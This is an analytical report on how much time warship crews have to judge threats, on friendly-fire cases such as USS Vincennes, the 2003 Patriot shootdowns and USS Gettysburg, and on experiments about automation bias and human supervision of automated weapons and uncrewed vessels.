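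A group of boats is much harder. If the crew wants to sort them all before any comes within 2 km, it has about seven and a half minutes. An officer who considers them one at a time has 44 seconds for each of ten boats, or 22 seconds for each of twenty, which is not much more than a captain had for a ballistic missile in the Red Sea. Several sailors can study different boats at once, but one officer normally has to weigh their reports. A boat that looked harmless at 8 km may also turn towards the ship at 3 km. Boats with missiles or rockets can fire from a distance, so the time they need to reach the ship matters less.

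Automation helps here by tracking every boat and pointing out changes of course. The current Phalanx has a camera and can also shoot at small, fast boats, but its rate of fire doesn't help the crew tell an attacker from a fisherman.

### The argument from speed

Prengaman and colleagues argue for automatic fire from a single example. A supersonic sea skimmer crosses their 10-mile horizon in 20 seconds, so a 15-second manual decision leaves five seconds for tracking, launch and the interceptor's flight. They conclude that the ship cannot have a person in the loop. The arithmetic is sound, and the same reasoning applies whenever the machine and the person together need more time than remains before impact. Whitely (2001), in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*, adds that this can happen in peacetime, citing the frigate USS Stark, which was not at war when an Exocet missile nearly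 sank it in the Persian Gulf in 1987.

However, the argument only rules out having a person approve each shot in the last seconds. Someone still decides beforehand whether to switch on an automatic mode. Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, also has one. Whitely describes an imaginary night attack on three amphibious ships in which the officers enter their instructions earlier in the evening. They approve the first engagements themselves and leave only the last ones to the system. The story comes from the laboratory that helped design the system, so it is evidence of what the designers intended rather than how crews behave.

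Prengaman and colleagues acknowledge that a system that fires automatically may fire at the wrong thing, with little or no time for anyone to intervene. The designers therefore set limits on how often each kind of false action may occur. The system may fire a missile automatically at a false target only a hundredth as often as it may wrongly recommend an engagement to a person. For an automatic Phalanx burst, the limit is a tenth of the rate for recommendations. The actual rates are classified. To meet the stricter limits, the system has to collect more radar observations, so it waits longer before it fires. The method works mainly by filtering out echoes that are not real objects. It is less help in preventing fire on friendly aircraft, such as the one the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down in December 2024.

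The argument that people think too slowly is much weaker for attacks on other ships and on the shore, because the attacker usually chooses the moment. American planners picked the maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas before the boats set out, and Ukrainian operators hunted the Sergei Kotov for almost two days. If an operator in such an attack needs another 15 seconds, the likely result is a missed opportunity. Jamming can take the decision away from an operator, but that is a communications problem and doesn't support the argument. The argument is stronger in open war, when two warships within missile range are searching for each other and the first to fire may win. Even then, finding and identifying the enemy takes most of the time, and the final approval adds little.

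In a skirmish, the hardest judgements usually come before anyone has launched a missile. An aircraft flying at 3,000 metres comes over the horizon of a radar mounted 20 metres above the sea at a distance of about 244 km. If it flies straight towards the ship at 250 metres per second, the crew has almost 13 minutes before it comes within 50 km, which is enough time to call the pilot, send an IFF query and consult a higher command. A sea-skimming missile leaves no time for these steps, but there is also much less doubt about what it is. Aircraft that take off nearby or turn towards the ship at short range are the dangerous exceptions, because the crew has to decide about as quickly as it would for a missile while still unsure of the aircraft's intent.

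### Buying time

A radar on a helicopter at 300 metres can detect the same sea skimmer about 81 km away. If the missile is heading for the ship under the helicopter, the faster version takes 81 seconds to arrive, and the three seconds left for a person become about 56. For this to work, the radar has to distinguish the missile from the waves and send its track to the ship without delay. An uncrewed vessel with a 10-metre mast, stationed 20 km from the ship in the direction of the threat, would add about 49 seconds against the slower missile and 15 against the faster. It would have to be on the side the missile came from, and its radio link would have to survive jamming.

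Other shipboard sensors can also give a crew more time to decide. Ousborne expected that an infrared sensor watching the horizon could, in some conditions, detect supersonic missiles at nearly twice the range of the surveillance radars of the day. Whitely describes a network that combines radar measurements from several ships, so one crew can use another ship's radar data.

Manoeuvring gives the crew a lot more time against boats but very little more against missiles. A ship that turns and runs at 30 knots gains five seconds against the slower missile and less than half a second against the faster one. Against a 35-knot boat first seen at 10 km, running increases the time from nine minutes to more than an hour. Staying further from a hostile coast also gives the crew more warning of anything launched from there. But a warship escorting tankers through a strait has little room to do either,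 and if it runs from the boats it leaves the tankers behind.

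## What went wrong when crews fought with automated weapons?

The deadliest mistake by a warship with an automated combat system unfolded over about seven minutes, far longer than a crew has to respond to a sea-skimming missile. In that accident, and in most of the others that investigators have studied closely, someone aboard or nearby had information that should have stopped the shot. The captains decided to fire in both cases involving American cruisers with the Aegis combat system, USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024. The US Army's Patriot batteries in the 2003 Iraq war are a useful comparison from land because they worked much more automatically.

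### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The fullest account is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the report of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry. Aegis had recorded the radar tracks and the operators' button presses, so Fogarty's team could compare the console data with the crew's memories.

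That morning Vincennes had gone north to help the frigate Elmer Montgomery, which was watching 13 gunboats challenge merchant ships. One of the boats fired on Vincennes's helicopter at about 06:15 Zulu (Greenwich time, three and a half hours behind Iran), and the cruiser opened fire on the boats at about 06:43. The airliner took off four minutes into the gunfight, from an airport that Iranian fighters also used.

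| Time (Zulu) | What the recorded data show | What the crew believed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft leaves Bandar Abbas, 47 nautical miles away, and is at 900 feet | The crew treats it as unidentified and assumes it is hostile |
| 06:49–06:50 | It climbs, sending a code that airliners use | Radio warnings begin, and an operator reports an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | It is 28 miles away | Vincennes tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns back. Headquarters agrees but insists on a warning first |
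| 06:52 | It passes the 20-mile point and climbs through 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire because no radar signal confirms a fighter |
| 06:53:45 | It is about 15 miles away and still climbing | Soon afterwards, the captain hears that it is descending |
| 06:54:05 | It is above 12,000 feet and still climbing | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | Two missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship | The crew still believes it is an F-14 |

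The misidentification began with one IFF reply. Airliners and military aircraft both answer in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner sent a Mode III code throughout its flight. At about 06:50, the identification operator picked up a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The reply did not recur, and the ship's main radar system did not register it.

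The operator had set the equipment to accept replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. This setting, called a range gate, had to be moved by hand to follow the aircraft as it flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day were carrying signals much farther than usual, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. General George Crist, the head of CENTCOM, reviewed the report and found this plausible, but nobody could confirm it. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but no one else in the combat information center questioned the F-14 label.

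The error about altitude is harder to explain. Captain Will Rogers received correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer on the air-defence team began reporting that it was descending, and towards the end he was yelling. His own console would have displayed a steady climb. Three other sailors supported his account, though perhaps not independently. Medical specialists whom Fogarty consulted suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is certain that an attack is under way rejects data that don't fit.

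Rogers could not easily catch the mistake. The large screens in front of him showed each contact's position, course and speed, but altitude appeared only as numbers on small readouts at individual consoles. He was using the main display to follow the gunboats, and he normally relied on his operators to read out the numbers. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship had just turned violently at 30 knots to bring another to bear. He had known about the aircraft for about four minutes, but Crist estimated that he had less than one minute to decide.

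The officer beside Rogers, his principal adviser on air defence, should have caught the error, because the correct altitude was on the console directly in front of him. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identified him as Commander Lustig. He passed on the reports without looking at the figures. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he told the inquiry. He had worked with those people and thought them reliable. Rogers had put him in that seat because he was the best air-defence officer aboard, but the move left a less experienced officer in the post that would normally have provided a second check.

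Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Crist thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it had changed the outcome. He also argued that without the F-14 label the contact would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe thought the decisive facts were that the aircraft had left a military airfield during a fight, was flying straight at the ship and did not answer warnings.

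Crowe meant this as a defence of the captain, but it is also a serious criticism of the procedure. Any airliner on the route to Dubai would have matched most of his description by flying normally. If the correct altitude and IFF code could not have saved it, its pilots could only have answered the radio or turned away. Five of the nine warnings went out on a military distress frequency that airliners do not normally monitor. The regional command had also told ships in written guidance to treat all tracks from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and Crist ordered a correction.

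Both reviewers concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he knew. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, went further and withdrew an administrative censure that Crist had reported, according to Carlucci's memorandum in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, but he wanted its designers to put "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens and separate crucial information from the rest.

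The false information also went up the chain of command to Crowe, who initially told the public that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared those statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all three. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged on American television that Vincennes had been in Iranian territorial waters, which weakened his argument that Iran was mainly responsible because its boats had started the fight.

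Later critics also pointed to the frigate Sides, about 18 miles to the east. Its crew judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. This suggests that a crew could read the data correctly at the time. But the two crews can't be compared fairly, because Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

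### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a land-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computer classifies tracks and, in automatic mode, can fire on them without a human deciding on each shot. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews killed three allied airmen in two shootdowns.

A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003 when a Patriot battery near the Iraqi border detected it. The computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars, and the display showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no answer and fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both airmen. A British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had probably failed, but it also blamed the computer's classification criteria, which were broad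 enough to fit a friendly jet. Part of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had a poor picture of the wider airspace. They had trained on generic threats, with little practice in recognising false alarms.

Ten days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

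In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that IFF had performed poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that the batteries did not share enough information with other forces. The panel also criticised how the Army operated the system. Patriot was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

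Those figures amount to more than 4,500 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. If each sortie had passed within view of a battery and the software had mistaken one in 4,500 for a missile, the crews would have seen about as many false missiles as real ones. Even a very accurate classifier can therefore be wrong about half the time when it reports a threat. The panel recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

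### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts when it fired at two of the carrier's own F/A-18s in the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose two crew members ejected, and narrowly missed the other. The Navy published its 152-page investigation in December 2025 but blacked out the names and many of the conclusions.

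The cruiser Gettysburg and the carrier Truman had little practice working together. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the strike group, according to the investigation as reported in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A shortage of Navy refuelling ships had cut a joint exercise before the deployment from ten days to two, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Truman reached the Middle East on 14 December (FlightGlobal's *US Navy Super Hornet shot down over Red Sea*), and Gettysburg followed on the 18th. Three days later the group launched its first strike on the Houthis. Gettysburg took no part in planning the strike, and its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

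Air Force Times gives the most detailed chronology from the investigation.

| Time (Zulu, 21 December) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The strike begins |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | The group's Link 16 data network is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign some of the strike jets to air defence |
| Shortly before 23:25 | The jets return to the carrier while Gettysburg changes its watch and lands a helicopter |
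| 23:25–23:26 | Gettysburg fires one missile at each of two jets. The strike group's lawyer notices friendly tracks, and a voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
| Until about 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain gives no order to stop |

Published reports give different times for the attack, partly because of time zones. 23:25 Zulu on 21 December was 02:25 on 22 December in Yemen, which explains why the Navy uses the later date. TWZ reports that the attack happened shortly before 2 a.m. local time, which does not match. If the ships were keeping Egyptian time, an hour behind Yemen, their clocks would have read 01:25, which is somewhat closer. The Zulu times are safer to use because they come from the investigation's chronology.

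The jets had two automatic ways to identify themselves, and both were unreliable. The cruiser's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. Old replies sometimes stayed on the display, and replies in the newest military mode sometimes did not appear or did not match the ships' shared radar tracks. Link 16 should have provided a separate check, because every aircraft on the network automatically broadcasts its position and identity. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a Station HYPO blog article, explains this broadcast and adds that the jet was reportedly not transmitting on the network when Gettysburg fired.

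The crew could have allowed for these faults, but nobody had reported them properly up the chain of command, and the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working. They also had less radar data than usual. The helicopter landing had forced them to reduce the ship's radar coverage until shortly before they fired, and the radar on the group's airborne warning aircraft also had problems.

Neither system identified the jets, so the cruiser's team labelled them "unknown". The team itself then inferred that they were hostile. Observers on Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, so anything still flying towards the carrier looked like an incoming weapon. Fabey notes in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* that the group had spent several hours defending itself against cruise missiles and drones. When the jets came in to land,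 the team mistook them for more cruise missiles.

The cruiser's crew missed or ignored some cease-fire calls. The carrier's staff was also slow to respond. The battle watch captain, who could have ordered the cruiser to stop, did nothing for almost five minutes. An immediate order would probably not have saved the first jet, because the missile was already in the air, but it could have mattered to a third, which Gettysburg had also targeted but never fired on. The second jet escaped because its pilot accelerated and the missile's motor burned out, so the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

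Investigators judged the captain's decision wrong given all the information available to him. They acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had left him with a poor understanding of the situation, which his team had failed to correct. The Navy relieved him of command about a month after the accident. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment problems and lack of practice.

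The Navy's public account emphasizes people more than equipment. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, weak "forceful backup" (sailors speaking up when a superior is making a mistake) and poor cohesion. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed, although it lists the IFF malfunction among the causes. But in their verdict on the captain, the investigators explicitly mention the deficient condition of both IFF and Link 16.

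Officers who briefed reporters said the IFF problem also affected other ships, and the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the accident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The Navy has also started a retraining programme. That spending is hard to explain if human error alone caused the accident.

### The frigate Hessen, February 2024

Ten months before the Gettysburg accident, the crew of the German frigate Hessen made a similar mistake in the Red Sea. While on a European Union mission to protect merchant ships, they fired two missiles at an American Reaper drone. Both missiles malfunctioned and fell into the sea.

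The drone had not identified itself, and the German defence ministry said the crew had asked nearby allies about it before firing. Nobody claimed it, reportedly because it was flying for a separate American operation. The check was sensible, but it could only work if it reached someone who knew about the flight. The drone survived because of a technical fault, so the incident drew much less public scrutiny than a successful shot would have.

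### Cases from the Iran war

Several cases of mistaken or disputed identity have already occurred in the war that began in 2026. Most are too recent to have a timeline like the one for Vincennes, and none is known to involve a warship's automated defences.

The largest loss came on the third day of fighting. Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. CENTCOM put the incident at 11:03 p.m. Eastern time on 1 March, which was just after 7 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait.

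A Kuwaiti fighter pilot probably shot down the three jets, although the phrase "air defences" suggests a ground battery like Patriot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter, and TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relays a similar report from The Wall Street Journal. By September, the Congressional Research Service listed the jets as friendly-fire losses (Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*). If a pilot did fire, the case is evidence of poor coordination between allies, not of a fault in an automated ground system.

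An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes CENTCOM's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" and its statement that a full investigation was under way. The pilot ejected safely, and a sea drone carried out the rescue. An unnamed American official said near misses of this kind were common in the strait because aircraft have to fly close to the drones and missiles they are hunting (IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026)). If so, the published accidents are a small part of the problem.

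Identification is disputed at sea too. American forces destroyed two boats in the September clash over the Saildrone. Iranian state media then reported an attack on two fishing boats and said several fishermen were missing. Associated Press' *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* (2026) includes both accounts. The crews could have been fishermen and still have tried to take the drone. Without video or a published inquiry, outsiders can't tell what the American forces saw before they fired.

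The opposite mistake is to miss a real attack. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait after radar failed to detect it and no alarm sounded. The Army blamed nobody and concluded in its report that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties (Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026)). The strike came about a day before the F-15E shootdowns in the same country. Such attacks help explain why crews under attack hesitate to assume that an unknown contact is harmless.

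### Faults of machines, people and procedure

| Case | Machine | People | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Accurate radar data, but no altitude on the main screens and an IFF range gate that did not follow the aircraft | False reports of a descent, which a senior officer did not check | Guidance that treated tracks from Iran as hostile |
| Patriot | Aircraft classified as missiles; poor IFF | Trust in the computer's classification | Largely automatic operation with little outside information |
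| Gettysburg | Faulty IFF and degraded Link 16 | A wrong decision to fire, then a slow response to cease-fire calls | Faults not reported to the watch, a strike plan not shared and little joint practice |
| Hessen | Missiles that malfunctioned | A friendly drone taken for a threat | No way to learn of a separate American flight |

In 2003, Patriot gave its crews a false classification, so an operator who trusted the display was likely to fire. Telling crews to be more sceptical of their computers might have helped then, but it would not have prevented the altitude error aboard Vincennes in 1988, when the ship's display correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing. A crew needs to know which of its data are reliable at any given moment, and experiments on automation bias suggest that people find this difficult.

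Classifying a fault in the table is partly a matter of judgement. Lustig could have read the altitude on his console, so his failure to read it was a human error. But a designer could also have put the altitude on the large screen, where several people would have seen it. Whether a navy blames the officer or the screen determines whether it changes its training or its equipment. Crowe defended the crew but asked for a better display.

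In all four cases the crew treated silence as a sign of danger. The Vincennes crew heard no answer to their radio calls, and the other crews received no usable identification. A correct IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing one can mean an enemy, a broken transponder or a fault in the ship's own equipment.

An unreported IFF fault is dangerous because it leads a crew to read too much into a contact's silence. Suppose that enemy aircraft never give a correct reply and that 2% of friendly aircraft also fail to do so. Silence then multiplies the odds that a contact is hostile by 50. If a fault on the ship hides half of all friendly replies, silence only doubles the odds. The percentages are illustrative, but Gettysburg's watch was in a similar position. The sailors thought their IFF was working, so they gave silence far more weight than they should have.

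These failures were all procedural. Someone has to tell the next watch that a system is unreliable, and someone has to tell the air-defence ship when friendly aircraft are returning. Crews also need a rule for what to do when the usual checks are missing. More time might have let a pilot answer or an officer look at another screen, but it would not have supplied these warnings or this rule.

We can learn little from these cases about how often such mistakes happen. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times by the time of the Gettysburg accident, but nobody has published a matching count of friendly and civilian aircraft that crews correctly left alone, so we can't calculate an error rate. We also can't tell from these cases whether more automation would have helped. Software might have caught the false altitude on Vincennes, but an automatic system using Crowe's criteria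 for a threat could have fired at the airliner anyway.

Hindsight also biases accident reports. Investigators know which track was the airliner and can spend weeks on a few minutes of data, so a warning that was one of many at the time looks obvious afterwards. The same confusion and unchecked reports may also be common in engagements that end well, in which case they explain less about the accident than they seem to. Successful decisions are rarely studied as closely. On 2 July 1988, the day before Vincennes fired, the cruiser USS Halsey warned off an Iranian F-14 that looked threatening. Crowe's review covers the episode in one sentence and does not describe how the crew judged the pilot's intentions.

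## Can people check a machine's judgement in seconds?

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can measure how often people make mistakes, because they control the machine's advice and usually know the correct answer. They have found that people who are unsure what they have seen often accept bad advice, but that people deciding whether to approve a strike may trust a machine less than a human colleague.

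Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine does not report. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

### How often is an alarm right?

Suppose that a ship in a strait has 50 contacts around it, two of them hostile. Its classifier, the software that labels each contact, catches 95% of hostile contacts and raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones. On average it flags 1.9 of the two hostile contacts and 2.4 of the 48 harmless ones. Only 1.9 of its 4.3 alarms, or 44%, are right. In general,

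P(hostile given an alarm) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of contacts that are hostile, s is the share of hostile contacts that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless contacts that it flags by mistake.

If 20 of the 50 contacts were hostile, as they might be in open battle, 93% of the same classifier's alarms would be right. A crew that learned to trust its alarms in battle would therefore trust them too much in a skirmish, even though the software had not changed. The absence of an alarm is much better evidence, because only about one in 460 unflagged contacts in the strait is hostile.

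An officer who checks these alarms has to reject more than half of them. Suppose the officer judges contacts without relying on the classifier and is right 80% of the time. If the ship fires only when the classifier flags a contact as hostile and the officer agrees, 76% of its targets will be hostile, up from 44% with the classifier alone. This improvement depends on the officer sticking to their own judgement when it differs from the classifier's output.

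### When people give way

Around 2003, the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight, and expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should recommend which missile to send against a target that had just appeared.

In one experiment, 64 engineering students received an hour and a half of training and a printed table of missiles and targets. Each student made one decision with the table alone and another with added symbols that ranked three candidate missiles. For half the students, the computer's recommendation was wrong because its algorithm could not take an intelligence report into account.

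The symbols made the students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate. When the recommendation was wrong, more students chose the wrong missile. Cummings and Guerlain decided that the software should find the missiles able to reach the target, because that search is tedious and suits a computer, but should not rank them for the operator. Each student made only one aided decision, so the evidence is weak, though later work with more decisions suggests the same.

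Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the task much more uncertain. In a simulated drone mission, 135 participants each completed 12 trials. In each trial they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answer. Participants did not know that its responses were random.

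When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58% of the time. Their first answers were 72% accurate, but accuracy after a disagreement fell to 54%, little better than guessing. If their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot disagreed, these figures imply that they changed about half of their correct answers and about 70% of their wrong ones. They mostly changed their answers when they were unsure, and felt no more confident afterwards.

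An officer in the strait who gave way to the machine as often as these participants did would gain little from checking. The share of the ship's targets that were hostile would fall from 76% to 52%, compared with 44% for the classifier alone. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because the participants were less willing to relabel civilians as enemies than to relabel enemies as civilians.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random. Participants learned whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it had finished extensive testing or was still in testing.

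They changed their answers in 23% of the trials with advice. A random adviser disagrees about half the time, so they switched to its answer in up to 46% of disagreements, which is not far below Holbrook's figure. People with a moderate background in AI were the most easily swayed. Horowitz and Kahn's model predicts that people with the least background change an answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those in the middle of the scale and 16% for those at the top. If background causes the difference, a short introductory course could leave a crew more trusting of AI advice than no course would.

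However, the participants could barely do the task even without a time limit. In the untimed practice rounds, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, and guessing would have produced 2.5. It is reasonable for people who can't tell the aircraft apart to listen to an adviser that seems competent, so much of the switching was not bias.

### When people trust the machine too little

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky describe two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially when heavy collateral damage was likely. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no automation bias, but in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary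 Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

A reader of Schneier's blog post about the experiments, *AI for Military Support* (2026), wondered whether people behave differently when researchers are watching, and pointed to reports that operators in Gaza approved targets from the Israeli system Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think early reports of such hasty approvals were probably wrong, so the reports are weak evidence against the experiment.

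A more serious limit is that the experiments measured participants' willingness to approve a strike rather than their accuracy. Participants who distrusted the AI system in general might still have missed a particular mistake. The experiments also compared sources of information, whereas Holbrook's participants had their own answer to keep or abandon.

In experiments by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI input did not detectably change people's decisions, apparently because they were confident in what they could see for themselves. This helps explain why the other results seem to conflict. People rely on a machine when their own perception is weak, and resist it when they can see the situation clearly or when a mistake could kill many civilians. An officer in a combat information center depends on displays, so their own perception of the situation is usually weak.

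Kahn and colleagues cite USS Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion and write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The US Navy's investigation doesn't support this, since Aegis had made no such identification for the crew to reject.

### From students to trained crews

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country experiment. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of trials with advice, compared with 23% for the other group. An officer who changed answers as often as the cadets did would raise the share of hostile targets in the strait example from 44% to just over 60%.

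The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. The comparison group changed theirs almost equally often for both. Both groups responded similarly to human and algorithmic advisers.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and military decisions may explain the results. Skill at the task probably also accounts for part of the difference. The cadets recognised aircraft correctly 77% of the time in practice, against 52% for the comparison group. In the original experiment, people with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, while those with no correct answers did so more than 25% of the time. This gives navies a reason to let sailors practise identifying contacts without the machine's label, so that they have a well-founded opinion of their own when the label differs.

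The advisers in these tests were wrong half the time, while a shipboard system may work correctly for months before it makes a serious mistake. That reliability puts trained crews at a disadvantage that the tests did not reproduce. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A sailor who has seen a thousand correct labels has good reason to trust the next one and little practice in spotting errors. The US Army had trained its Patriot crews to trust the software before the 2003 shootdowns.

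Professional training doesn't remove automation bias either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even among pilots. It recommends qualification standards for users, because misunderstanding what a system can do is a significant cause of harm.

Participants in these experiments were also in no danger, whereas a ship's crew might die after dismissing a correct warning, which pushes them towards firing. But sailors can ask a colleague or call the aircraft, which most participants could not do. The finding that uncertain people lean on advice probably applies at sea, but there is no good reason to expect the same percentages.

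### How many vessels can one person supervise?

An operator who supervises several uncrewed vessels has even less time to check each one. Researchers estimate the limit with the formula

vessels per operator = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a vessel can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it. Waiting time is how long the vessel waits because the operator is busy or has not noticed that it needs attention.

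If each boat can run alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one person can manage 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7 boats, provided no boat has to wait. If each boat waits 20 seconds for attention, the number falls to 120 ÷ 40 + 1 = 4 boats.

Each boat takes up 20 seconds of a 140-second cycle, so seven would also leave the operator no spare time. Simulator research suggests that performance drops sharply once people are busy more than about 70% of the time. This operator would be busy 57% of the time with four boats and 71% with five, so the 70% threshold gives much the same limit as the formula with waiting.

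The 70% threshold comes from a simulation in which 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 redirectable Tomahawk missiles and sent them to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when handling 17 aircraft rather than 10 or 11.

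Those numbers are higher than four because a cruise missile in flight needs little attention. It follows a planned route and does not have to avoid fishing boats or assess whether another vessel is about to attack. The formula accounts for this through neglect time, which depends on the task as well as the machine. On a quiet ocean passage, one person could supervise 31 boats if each ran alone for half an hour and then needed a minute of attention. Near unidentified craft, each boat might need 20 seconds of attention after every 30 seconds alone, which would limit one person to two boats, or one if the boats have to wait 20 seconds for attention.

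The formula also gives only an average, but boats that travel together tend to need help at the same time. If seven boats meet the same group of unknown vessels and the operator spends 20 seconds on each, the last boat waits two minutes for its turn. A 35-knot craft covers more than two kilometres in that time.

Claims that one operator can control many boats therefore mean little unless they specify the task. MarineLink's *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats* describes a demonstration, organised by the US Joint Staff, in which one person directed three boats built by MARTAC to swarm a target. The article treats this as a milestone because uncrewed systems have traditionally needed several operators each. The claim is credible, since three boats is within most of the limits above. But an order to converge on one target requires only a single judgement about that target, so the demonstration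 is not evidence that one person could assess three different contacts at once.

Better software can lengthen neglect time, which is how a navy would get from three boats per operator to 30. On a passage this carries little risk, because the software only has to avoid collisions and stay on course. In a fight, a boat that needs less attention also makes more judgements that nobody has checked. A navy could therefore raise the number of boats per operator simply by letting the operator check less.

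### Displays that show the machine's reasoning

After the Vincennes accident, the US Navy started the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. Its researchers found that experienced officers usually recognise a familiar pattern rather than compare a list of options. If the facts don't fit a pattern, they construct a story to explain them.

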